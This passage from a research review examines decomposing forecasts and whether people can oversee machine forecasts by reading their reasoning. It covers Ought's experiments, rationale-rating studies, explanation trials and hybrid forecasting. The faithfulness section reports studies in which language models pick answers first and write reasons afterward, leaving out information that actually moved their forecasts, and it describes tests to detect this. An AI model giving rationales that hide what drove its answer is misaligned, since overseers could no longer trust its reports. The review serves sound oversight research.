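Most probability forecasts leave less room for such gains. A direct guess about car accidents can easily be too low by a factor of a hundred, but a forecast of 30% can be too low by a factor of 3.3 at most. The probability forecasts most like the car accident question are very small ones, such as Samotsvety's estimate of a Londoner's nuclear risk, where members' direct answers differed enormously. MacGregor and Armstrong's reasoning also applies to very small numbers, but the extreme values they tested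 were all large.

### Which sub-questions would change the forecast

The film estimate combines its parts by arithmetic. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for sub-questions of another kind: nearer events whose outcomes would change a forecast about something distant. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, arrange such events in a branching diagram and calculate the value of each. The value is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning the answer would remove on average. The standard measure of uncertainty for a probability *p* is its entropy:

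H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the forecaster is certain, and it reaches its maximum of 0.693 when *p* is 50%. Suppose a user gives a city's planned tram line a 40% chance of opening by 2030. Her forecast has an entropy of 0.673. She considers two sub-questions.

| | Will the council approve the money this year? | Will the main builder go bankrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 50% | 2% |
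| Her forecast for the tram line after "yes" | 60% | 5% |
| Her forecast after "no" | 20% | 40.7% |
| Average entropy once she knows the answer | 0.587 | 0.666 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 13% | 1% |

The average entropy for the council question is 0.5 × H(0.6) + 0.5 × H(0.2), or 0.587. A bankruptcy would change her forecast more than the council's decision would, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth little. Her forecasts after "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance of each answer, average 40%, as they must under the law of total probability.

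McCaslin and colleagues applied this to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, wrote 75 sub-questions from the interviews, and had eight superforecasters supply the probabilities. They then compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews removed nine times as much uncertainty on average as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). The most valuable question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffective response, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

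The rankings are not very reliable. The top question for 2030 ranked first partly because of one rater's strong opinion, and every question had at least one rater who would have learned little or nothing from it. The team also included a question picked at random from the bottom half of a quick first screening, and that question came second of the seven for 2030 when 11 experts rated the questions more carefully.

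The calculation also depends entirely on the forecaster's own beliefs. It shows which answers she expects would change her forecast, but those changes could make the forecast worse. If she wrongly thinks the council's decision is irrelevant, the question about it gets a value of zero. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 onward whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Meanwhile, a person overseeing a machine's forecast could use the calculation to decide which parts to read first.

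### Finding and repairing failing steps

Ought tested question-splitting with language models while building Elicit. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) began with a simple program that picked the most relevant paragraph of a scientific paper and answered a question from it. They ran it on papers for which they knew the right answers, used the record of each failure to find the step that had gone wrong, changed that step and tried again.

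One task was to say whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. The program got 14 of 48 trials wrong, always because it had picked a paragraph that did not clearly describe the placebo. The researchers then added two lines of reasoning copied from how they read such papers themselves. In the first, the program checked each paragraph for signs of a placebo and combined the results. In the second, it listed the groups of patients in the trial and checked whether any had received a placebo. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%. According to the records, almost all of the improvement came from checking each paragraph.

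| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there was a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well patients kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Splitting the question explains only part of these scores. On the language-processing papers, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and worked examples in the prompt raised it to 69%. Extra steps sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding a step that discarded unnecessary paragraphs reduced accuracy on the treatment question from 61% to 54%. A keyword search with no language model was right about the presence of a placebo 94% of the time.

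Splitting could also correct a weakness in the models of that period, which often failed to combine facts they could state separately. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which models failed about 40% of compound questions even though they had answered every sub-question correctly.

This method would be harder to apply to forecasting, because the people repairing the steps always had the right answers to compare against. Developers can use the outcomes of past events instead, but a single outcome cannot prove a forecast wrong, so it doesn't show that a step failed the way a wrong description of a placebo does.

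### A test on current forecasting models

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested splitting on 500 questions about late 2025, drawn from a set that included one on whether New Zealand would recognise the State of Palestine. For each question, an automated researcher wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read these forecasts along with the research on the main question and gave a probability. Gemini also forecast every question without the sub-questions.

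The sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The evidence for this improvement is borderline, although Bosse and colleagues call it significant. When they repeatedly drew new samples from the 500 questions, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

Even if the gain is real, splitting may not have caused it. The sub-questions brought in more research, most of it from two days later. A fairer comparison would put the same effort into the undivided question. Yuan and colleagues made such a comparison and found that averaging repeated forecasts of the original question produced most of the improvement.

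The sub-questions mainly improved calibration, reducing the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.008. The score for telling likely events from unlikely ones got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. These figures are noisy, with only 500 questions, but they suggest that a simpler correction might have achieved much of the gain. On the full set of 1,499 questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the events happened, so lowering every forecast somewhat would have helped.

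Metaculus's surveys of bot makers do not settle the matter either, for sub-questions or for base rates.

### Accuracy and ease of checking

The film estimate is easy to check because a reader can redo the arithmetic. Someone who knows how many families owned cameras can replace the student's 70% and get a new answer. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* similarly suggests keeping the structure of other people's forecasts but using one's own probabilities, because it is easier to correct a flawed model than to build a new one.

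A reader can do this even when splitting has made the original answer worse, but the parts that are easy to look up may not contain the main error. In the question about Argentine immigrants, the median estimate of the US population was wrong by a factor of about two, which anyone could have corrected from an almanac. The typical answer was wrong by a factor of 47, so most of the error was elsewhere.

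Reppert and colleagues cite experiments by Xie and colleagues (2022) in which people were better at judging whether a model was right when they could ask it sub-questions.

Bosse and colleagues' method may improve accuracy without making the forecast much easier to check. The reader gets several more forecasts and the research behind them, but no formula connects these forecasts to the final number. Gemini 3 Pro was also given the original research, so it could have made its forecast without using the sub-questions. As Xu notes, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the written reasoning is especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

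Reppert and colleagues describe a way to ensure that the earlier steps contribute to the answer. The final step receives only the results of those steps, and nothing else from which it could work out the answer. A reviewer who finds a mistake in those results then has good reason to doubt the conclusion. But withholding information can make answers less accurate. Some of Ought's programs gave wrong answers because the paragraphs they passed on did not identify the trial they described.

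## Can people judge reasoning by reading it? Rating and verification experiments

A person who oversees a forecast by reading it has to tell good reasoning from bad before anyone knows the outcome. Ought assumed that users could do this for parts of a forecast when they couldn't evaluate the whole. Researchers have tested this by comparing readers' ratings of rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts, by showing judges single pieces of an argument, and by giving people machine advice that was sometimes wrong.

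### Sixty patterns of reasoning

The largest test uses the rationales that volunteers wrote during the ACE tournament. Karvetski and colleagues listed 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and recorded in advance how they expected each to relate to accuracy. They expected forecasts to be better when the rationale showed "Statistical Reasoning", which means looking at past cases, for example to find a base rate. They expected worse forecasts with "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view.

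The researchers used each volunteer's first rationale on each yes/no question, provided it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words. In one rationale, written on 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, because little time was left and Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

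GPT-4o read each rationale with its question and forecast, and scored each pattern as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The researchers combined the scores into one number, weighting each pattern by how well it had predicted accuracy in other rationales. To measure accuracy without penalizing forecasters for answering hard questions, they took the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the question and subtracted the forecaster's own.

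The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. The correlations for older methods of text analysis were 0.06 and 0.39. The correlations for single forecasts are lower partly because luck strongly affects the accuracy of any one forecast. As a rough guide, if scores and accuracy both followed a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two rationales would belong to the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time, and the higher-scoring of two forecasters would be the more accurate one about 67% of the time.

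Agreement between the rationale and the stated probability had the largest positive weight of any pattern. Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight for single forecasts, and oversimplification had the largest for forecasters. Causal arguments appeared in 77% of rationales and statistics in only 19%. The researchers dropped every pattern found in fewer than 1% of the volunteers' rationales, including splitting a question into parts, so the study gives no evidence about whether people who split questions forecast better.

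The score was much better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. The lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse, but accuracy improved little above that. This limits what a user can gain by choosing forecasts for their rationales. When the researchers kept only the 10 or 20 best-scoring of 30 forecasts on a question, the median was hardly more accurate than the median of all 30, probably because most bad forecasts already have little effect on a median.

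### How people rated the rationales

In the last ACE season, other forecasters who had already forecast the same questions rated some of the rationales for usefulness from one to five. They used a checklist from the project's training, which included comparing the event with past cases and considering other perspectives. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales, and later repeated the comparison on a second set of forecasts from 2025. The table shows the correlations with accuracy.

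| | ACE, single forecasts | ACE, forecasters | 2025 data, single forecasts | 2025 data, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model score | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Average human rating | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

In the ACE data, the gap for single forecasts is large. The gap for forecasters is based on only 141 people and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.097).

Human ratings depended heavily on the length of the rationale. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the ratings and −0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The raters recognized many of the right patterns, preferring facts and concrete reasoning to gut feelings, but they misjudged how much each pattern should count. When the researchers considered length and all the patterns together, length had the largest weight in predicting the ratings. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting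 accuracy, but raters hardly marked rationales down for it.

The raters also disagreed, with an average correlation of only 0.33 between two raters. This doesn't explain the weak connection with accuracy, because each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and averaging removes most of the noise. But a single reader would do worse than the table suggests. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, one person's ratings would correlate at only about 0.04 with the accuracy of single ACE forecasts.

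The ACE comparison gave the language model advantages over the human raters, though. GPT-4o was given the probability as well as the text, while the raters were given only the text and could not notice when the two did not match. The researchers had also fitted the model's weights to accuracy in earlier seasons, but from the raters they had only opinions of usefulness. GPT-4o's training text may also have included the outcomes, since the events happened years before that text ended in October 2023.

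The 2025 data, from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teamwork, avoid the last problem because the questions resolved after GPT-4o's training. They include 42,809 rationales for forecasts of quantities. The researchers applied the weights from the ACE data unchanged. This time people did slightly better than the model on single forecasts, and the difference was too large to be chance. The instructions may explain the improvement, since these raters judged how much a rationale helped them update their own forecast instead of how well it followed a checklist. But length was still the strongest predictor of their ratings, at 0.53.

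People can therefore learn something about accuracy from reading a rationale, but a track record is more informative. Across ACE seasons, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the language model's score of their rationales. Reading rationales is most useful for questions without a track record.

### When a model writes the rationale

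People wrote all of these rationales, and there are reasons to expect weaker results when a model writes them. The correlation of 0.51 was measured across different people, some of whom both forecast and write carelessly. A reviewer choosing between ten answers from one model can't rely on differences between writers, and has only the much weaker signal in single rationales. Models also rarely write that they are following a gut feeling, so the reviewer loses one of the clearest warnings. And a model can easily make any rationale longer and fill it with facts, which would probably raise the rationale's rating without improving the forecast.

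A direct test would compare ratings of model-written rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark, provides a related measurement. A language model scored other models' reasoning on five points:

- the choice of sources;
- the evidence taken from them;
- how well the reasoning brought the evidence together;
- whether the prediction followed from the reasoning;
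- whether the reasoning recognized uncertainty.

People then scored 170 of the predictions by the same rules, without seeing the model's scores. On average, their scores differed from the model's by less than half a point on a scale with a maximum of four. This suggests that a model can replace people as raters. It doesn't show that either can identify which forecasts will be accurate, because both may give high scores to the same misleading features.

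### Judges who saw only part of the argument

Ought had tested the assumption behind its proposal before it began working on forecasting. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and one answered honestly while the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. Both could argue as they liked but could not misquote the review.

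The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. They answered each question separately, and a new judge had to decide which answer to believe, asking further questions if necessary. Ought called this way of dividing an evaluation into small tasks factored evaluation. If it worked, people with little time could supervise experts who knew far more than they did.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Participants struggled to find good questions to ask, and many of their tactics suited only this game. A careless mistake by one judge could decide the result, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and let them vote. The number of tasks also grew quickly; in an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts would agree on a single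 line of questioning to follow.

Ought then ran the simpler experiment on film reviews. It showed each judge a single step of an argument and passed the argument only if the judges accepted every step. An expert who had read the whole review wrote each argument, and at least four judges assessed each step. As a check, Ought asked people to guess whether the claims were true without seeing any evidence. They got 20 of 51 right, so people could not tell from the claims alone which were true.

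With the scoring rule that worked best, judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. They were correct on 69% of the claims, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, and under a more ordinary rule slightly fewer than 60% of the verdicts were correct. The judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Two-level arguments did not do clearly better than one-level ones, although Ought's plan depended on adding levels.

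The ordinary rule also rejected 12 true claims, often because the evidence was indirect. One film review included a paragraph about the small humiliations a decent woman suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole was favourable, but no single sentence praised the film, so an expert could not show this with a few short quotations. A forecaster whose view rests on many small signs would have the same difficulty persuading someone who checks them one at a time.

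These results may not apply to arguments in general, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, knowing what the experiment was for. Ought stopped working on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and turned to forecasting. In Ought's *AMA*, an August 2022 question-and-answer session, staff said the findings had "seemed brittle" and had depended heavily on the choice of task. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was unsuitable. They thought building a product for real users would make it easier to choose tasks that mattered.

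### Explanations and wrong advice

Ought's judges knew that one expert was trying to mislead them, whereas people usually expect honest advice from a machine. An explanation can make them more willing to accept its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to decide whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer law-school admission test questions. The researchers chose items on which the machine was about as accurate as people. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right.

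In every group that received advice, participants saw the machine's answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted passage for reviews and an argument of one or two sentences for the admission test. A researcher prepared the arguments for correct answers from a textbook, and wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers because the textbook had none.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when shown the machine's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when also shown an explanation of the answer. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and admission questions, they made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

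On book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who didn't when the machine was wrong. Most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to rely on the machine less. Someone overseeing forecasts about 2050 could not learn this way.

Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the machine's reasoning. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the reasoning.

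### When an explanation lets people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through may take a long time, but anyone can quickly check a path that a machine has drawn. If the path crosses a wall, the person can reject it and look for another.

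An adviser whose answers people can check is useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a person labels 80% of images correctly, a machine labels 10% correctly, and the person can always tell when the machine is right. If the person accepts the machine's correct labels and labels the other images alone, their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Without a way to check, following the machine would lower the person's accuracy.

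Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the machine's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and machine together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the machine's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published.

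Forecasts are near the difficult end of this range, since nothing in a rationale can prove that an event has a 30% chance of happening. Even a maze becomes hard to check if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because a path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Similarly, if a rationale describes only one way an event could happen, the reader learns nothing about the other ways.

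Chance makes it difficult to define when a person should accept a forecast. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files, for whom a machine gives the same advice. One repays and the other defaults. It makes little sense to say that a lender was right to trust the machine in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld propose that people should accept advice when they can expect the machine to do better than they would. People can base that expectation on the machine's past accuracy on similar questions, without judging its explanation.

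### Adding an opposing argument

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that showing people both sides, which might counter misleading one-sided explanations, did not make their answers more accurate than showing them no arguments. Participants had limited time to look at a passage. Their accuracy was slightly worse with arguments and counter-arguments when they had little incentive to skip questions they were unsure about. An earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues also found mostly no benefit from arguments.

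Asking questions may help people more than reading prepared arguments. Two of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list let people interact with the machine's explanation. Ought's judges could also ask questions, but one of their experts was trying to deceive them. Critics can help only if they find the mistake, and obfuscated arguments make that difficult. Critics would also have to convince readers, who gave too much credit for length in the rating studies.

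### Whether the written reasoning produced the forecast

A reader could judge a model's written reasoning correctly and still be wrong about its forecast if the forecast did not come from that reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) calls a model's reasoning faithful if its steps are correct and the answer depends on them, so changing a step should change the answer. The paper cites several studies in which models often seemed to choose an answer first and then write reasons for it.

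Suppose an automated forecaster gives a tram line a 33% chance of opening on time, and its written reasoning lists a lawsuit as the main obstacle. A tester removes every article about the lawsuit and runs the forecast again. If the forecast rises and the new reasoning no longer mentions the lawsuit, the explanation has changed along with the number. If the forecast stays at 33%, the lawsuit was probably not the real reason for it. If removing a source that the reasoning never mentions changes the forecast, the model was using information that its reasoning left out.

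*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies this method to forecasting. It removes real evidence from the prompt in one test and inserts misleading evidence in another, then measures how much the model's stated probability changes. If that probability changes a lot, faithful reasoning should visibly change too. The paper also measures the change in the estimate from a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the model's answer is to be correct. The probe can reveal a reaction to the evidence even when the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

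A user without access to the model's internal activity can still change the evidence and compare the forecasts, but needs to run each version several times. If a model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the difference between two averages of ten answers has a standard error of about two points, so a shift of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

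Andrews and Sarkar found that an irrelevant remark about a phone battery disturbed a model's forecasts, which shows why such tests are useful. A model is unlikely to give the battery as a reason, so a reviewer who read only the rationale would probably miss its influence. Some automated forecasters also adjust the probability after the model has written its rationale, as the AIA Forecaster does with Platt scaling.

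Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If a person can check the path through a maze, it doesn't matter how the machine found it. This argument is weaker for forecasts, because the reader can verify the facts but not the final probability. She has to trust that the facts led to that number. If they didn't, correcting a false fact may not improve the forecast.

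Future models could make reasoning harder to test. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes a model that reasons by repeatedly updating internal numbers instead of writing out steps. The model can produce text about these internal states, but the answer doesn't depend on that text. A tester could still change the evidence, but could not edit a written step to see whether the answer changes.

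### Which parts people can check

People can check a claim most reliably when they know what a correct answer looks like. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) tested explanations of how an event described in a text should affect a numerical forecast. For example, the text might say that a road closure will halve traffic for three days. Human evaluators checked whether each of 60 explanations gave the right period, direction and size of the effect, and largely agreed with one another. In these tasks, however, the text determined the correct effect, whereas a reviewer of a real forecast often has to decide how large the effect should be.

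The table sorts the parts of a forecast by how well people seem able to check them. "Measured" means an experiment tested the ability directly, though not always on forecasts.

| Part of the forecast | How well people check it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a trusted source supports a fact | Well | Measured on factual questions; inferred for forecasts |
| Whether an explanation matches a stated period, direction and size | Well | Measured on model-written explanations |
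| Arithmetic | Probably well | Inferred, because a reader can repeat the calculation |
| The count behind a base rate | Probably well | Inferred, because a reader can look up the cases |
| The choice of cases for a base rate | Uncertain | Inferred, because the choice requires judgement |
| How much each consideration should count | Badly | Measured on human rationales |
| Whether evidence is missing | Badly | Measured on film reviews; inferred for forecasts |

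The count behind a base rate is easier to check than the choice of which cases to count. If a forecaster says that eight of 20 similar tram lines opened on time, a reader can look up all 20 and recount. She may find it much harder to decide whether the forecaster should have used only lines in the same country. If two of nine such lines opened on time, the base rate would be 22% instead of 40%, even though both counts were correct.

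Reviewers may notice more missing evidence if they form their own view before reading the machine's reasoning. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which people who saw an explanation first stayed too close to it. A reviewer could start by listing the ways the event could happen, then compare her list with the machine's. Researchers have proposed similar methods to make people think harder about machine advice, though these take more time and effort. The benefit for forecasts is an inference, and the method can only reveal omissions that the reviewer thinks of herself.

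## People forecasting with machine help: trials and observed use

Ought expected people and software to share the work for most of the handover. Trials can show whether a person with machine help forecasts better than a person alone. Now that some machines match professional forecasters, it also matters whether the pair forecasts better than the machine alone. The first large trial took place before language models could do this work.

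### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

After the ACE tournament, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether statistical models could improve a crowd's forecasts. Three systems competed throughout 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of one of them, SAGE, on 398 questions from April to November, such as what the price of gasoline in Nairobi would be that November.

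The 1,085 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and earned $20 for a weekly set of five forecasts. The organizers gave 538 of them a plain website. The SAGE team randomly assigned the other 547 to three versions of its own site, which could show a chart of past data for 177 of the questions. The table shows scores adjusted for the difficulty of each question, so 0 is about average. Lower scores are better.

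| What people could see | Average score | Score that marks off the best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No charts or model forecasts | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Charts of past data | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Charts and an ARIMA model's forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Charts, forecasts and tools for adjusting the model | 0.002 | −0.508 |

On average, people shown a model's forecast did no better than people using the plain website. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the forecasts helped only skilled people, who knew when to rely on them. The evidence is fairly weak, because scores were more spread out in the group shown the ARIMA forecast, which by itself would make the top quarter of that group look better. The team had added the adjustment tools because earlier research found that people accept a machine's advice more readily when they can change it, but participants hardly used them.

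SAGE's best method of combining forecasts did better than the control group's best method, with a Brier score of 0.3065 compared with 0.3398, on the older scale that runs to 2. But SAGE's method used the forecasts of both groups, so it drew on about twice as many people. The team later estimated that, of the 0.033 lead, about 31% came from a better way of combining the control group's own forecasts, 66% from adding the SAGE forecasters, and 3% from mixing in the machine's forecasts. Some of the SAGE forecasters had seen the machine's forecasts, so its full contribution was probably larger than 3%. On questions where the team had a strong model, crowds that had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than crowds that had not, but this difference could have been due to chance.

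The machine was more useful as a substitute for missing people. On questions with a data series, the best method gave the machine's forecast as much weight as those of eight average people. When the team deleted forecasts to imitate a smaller crowd, accuracy fell less if the machine's forecasts were included. A half-hour course on probability and how far to trust the models also improved people's later accuracy by about half a standard deviation compared with reading popular articles about forecasting.

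### A language model as an assistant

Language models can discuss a question with a forecaster, in addition to supplying a number. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people forecast six quantities with access to a chat assistant. The questions, listed in a 2024 preprint by Schoenegger and colleagues, included how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023 and how fast the Bitcoin network would be running at the end of that month. Participants answered on 21 November 2023.

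In one trial, three groups of people made forecasts with different AI assistants. The first group used GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to follow rules drawn from research on superforecasters. The second used the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. People with either GPT-4-Turbo assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

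Surprisingly, a deliberately bad adviser helped about as much as a good one. The assistants may have helped mainly by giving people a number of roughly the right size. Few people are likely to know even the approximate speed of the Bitcoin network, so an overconfident estimate from a model trained on text about it can still be much better than a guess. People may also have ignored the worst advice. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how much better people did than they would have alone, because everyone had some kind of assistant.

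The result also depended heavily on one question. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. A sample of 991 people gives a precise average for these six questions, but six questions are too few to show whether the result would hold on others. Schoenegger and colleagues call for more research on how robust the pattern is. They found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more, or that the assistants made people's answers so similar that combining the answers became less useful.

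### How people used the model

A smaller trial suggests that results may depend on how people use the advice. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley and put 78 of them in teams of three for the main study. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, but members entered their own forecasts. Fourteen teams had one of four language models to work with, and twelve had none. Afterwards, Ming grouped the people who had used a model by how they used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

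| Forecaster | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned with the model back and forth | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone (average) | 4 | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The results in the third and fourth rows are unreliable, though the third seems to count against human oversight and the fourth seems to show what good collaboration can achieve. Each group has only nine people, who may have come from a few teams, and teammates discussed the same questions together. Ming sorted people into the groups after the fact and doesn't say whether whoever did the sorting knew their scores.

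The nine people who reasoned back and forth also differed from the rest to begin with, scoring much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be wrong). Among people without a model, greater humility was strongly associated with lower error (a correlation of −0.66), so the nine might have forecast well without any help.

Comparing everyone who had a model with everyone who didn't is fairer, because access did not depend on how people chose to work. People with a model scored about 13.6 on average, weighting the three styles by the number of people in each. That is only slightly better than the 14.7 for people without one (lower is better). Most people with a model would have done better to copy its answers exactly. Even those who mostly adopted its answers scored 10.4, while the weakest of the four models scored 7.1 on its own.

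The best group scored 3.8, slightly worse than the market's 3.5, although Ming writes that the group matched or exceeded the market. The group's lead over the models' average was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Ming presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger trial that would, where possible, assign people to ways of working instead of sorting them afterwards.

### Asking a second person only when the first disagrees

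An organization can set a rule in advance for combining human and machine judgments, instead of leaving people to decide how far to trust the machine. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule for yes/no decisions. A person and a machine decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent. The rule gives the right answer if both people are right, or if exactly one of them is right and the machine is too:

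accuracy = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*

With *h* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.8, the rule is right 82.6% of the time. A majority vote of three people, which replaces *m* with *h*, is right 78.4% of the time. The rule also needs fewer people, an average of 1.38 per decision compared with 2.42 for a vote that asks the third person only to break a tie.

In this example the rule is also more accurate than the machine alone, but it won't be if the machine improves enough. Under the rule, people overrule the machine only when both of them disagree with it. When two people who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. If the machine is more accurate than that, letting them overrule it lowers accuracy overall.

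Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and two sets of forecasts. In all six, the rule was more accurate than a three-person vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. People tended to make the same mistakes, so two people who agreed were right less often than the calculation above assumes.

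One of the forecasting sets came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and the other compared members of the public with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Both tests turned probabilities into yes/no answers, so a forecast of 51% counted the same as one of 99%. The results might differ for a rule that combined the probabilities themselves.

The rule guarantees that at least one person approves every decision, which can matter for legal responsibility, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the reasoning. If the first person and the machine make the same mistake, the process ends without correcting it. In the example this happens 6% of the time, and it would happen more often if the person and the machine tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

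### When a weaker forecaster still adds accuracy

Averaging a forecaster's predictions with those of a less accurate forecaster can improve them if the two make different errors. Suppose a crowd gives a 70% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't, for a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). A machine gives the same events 95% and 45% and scores 0.1025. The averages, 82.5% and 37.5%, score 0.0856, which is better than either the crowd or the machine.

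*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts, using 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four language models answered the questions without searching for news. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models' answers with those forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, still improved on the forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but it could have been due to chance.

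The same arithmetic applies when the machine forecasts better than the person. Suppose the machine's forecasts are typically 10 percentage points away from the true probability and the person's are 20 points away, and neither is regularly too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives the person's forecast a weight of 20% and reduces the typical error to about 8.9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the person's forecast is zero. In general, the weaker forecaster should get a positive weight only if the correlation is lower than the stronger forecaster's typical error divided by the weaker one's, which here is 10/20, or 0.5.

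Users rarely know these numbers, particularly for a new machine or a new kind of question. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, proved that giving a small weight to a machine of uncertain accuracy helps on average if its forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. When the errors do tend to go the same way, the machine has to be more informative, or the person less accurate, for the guarantee to hold.

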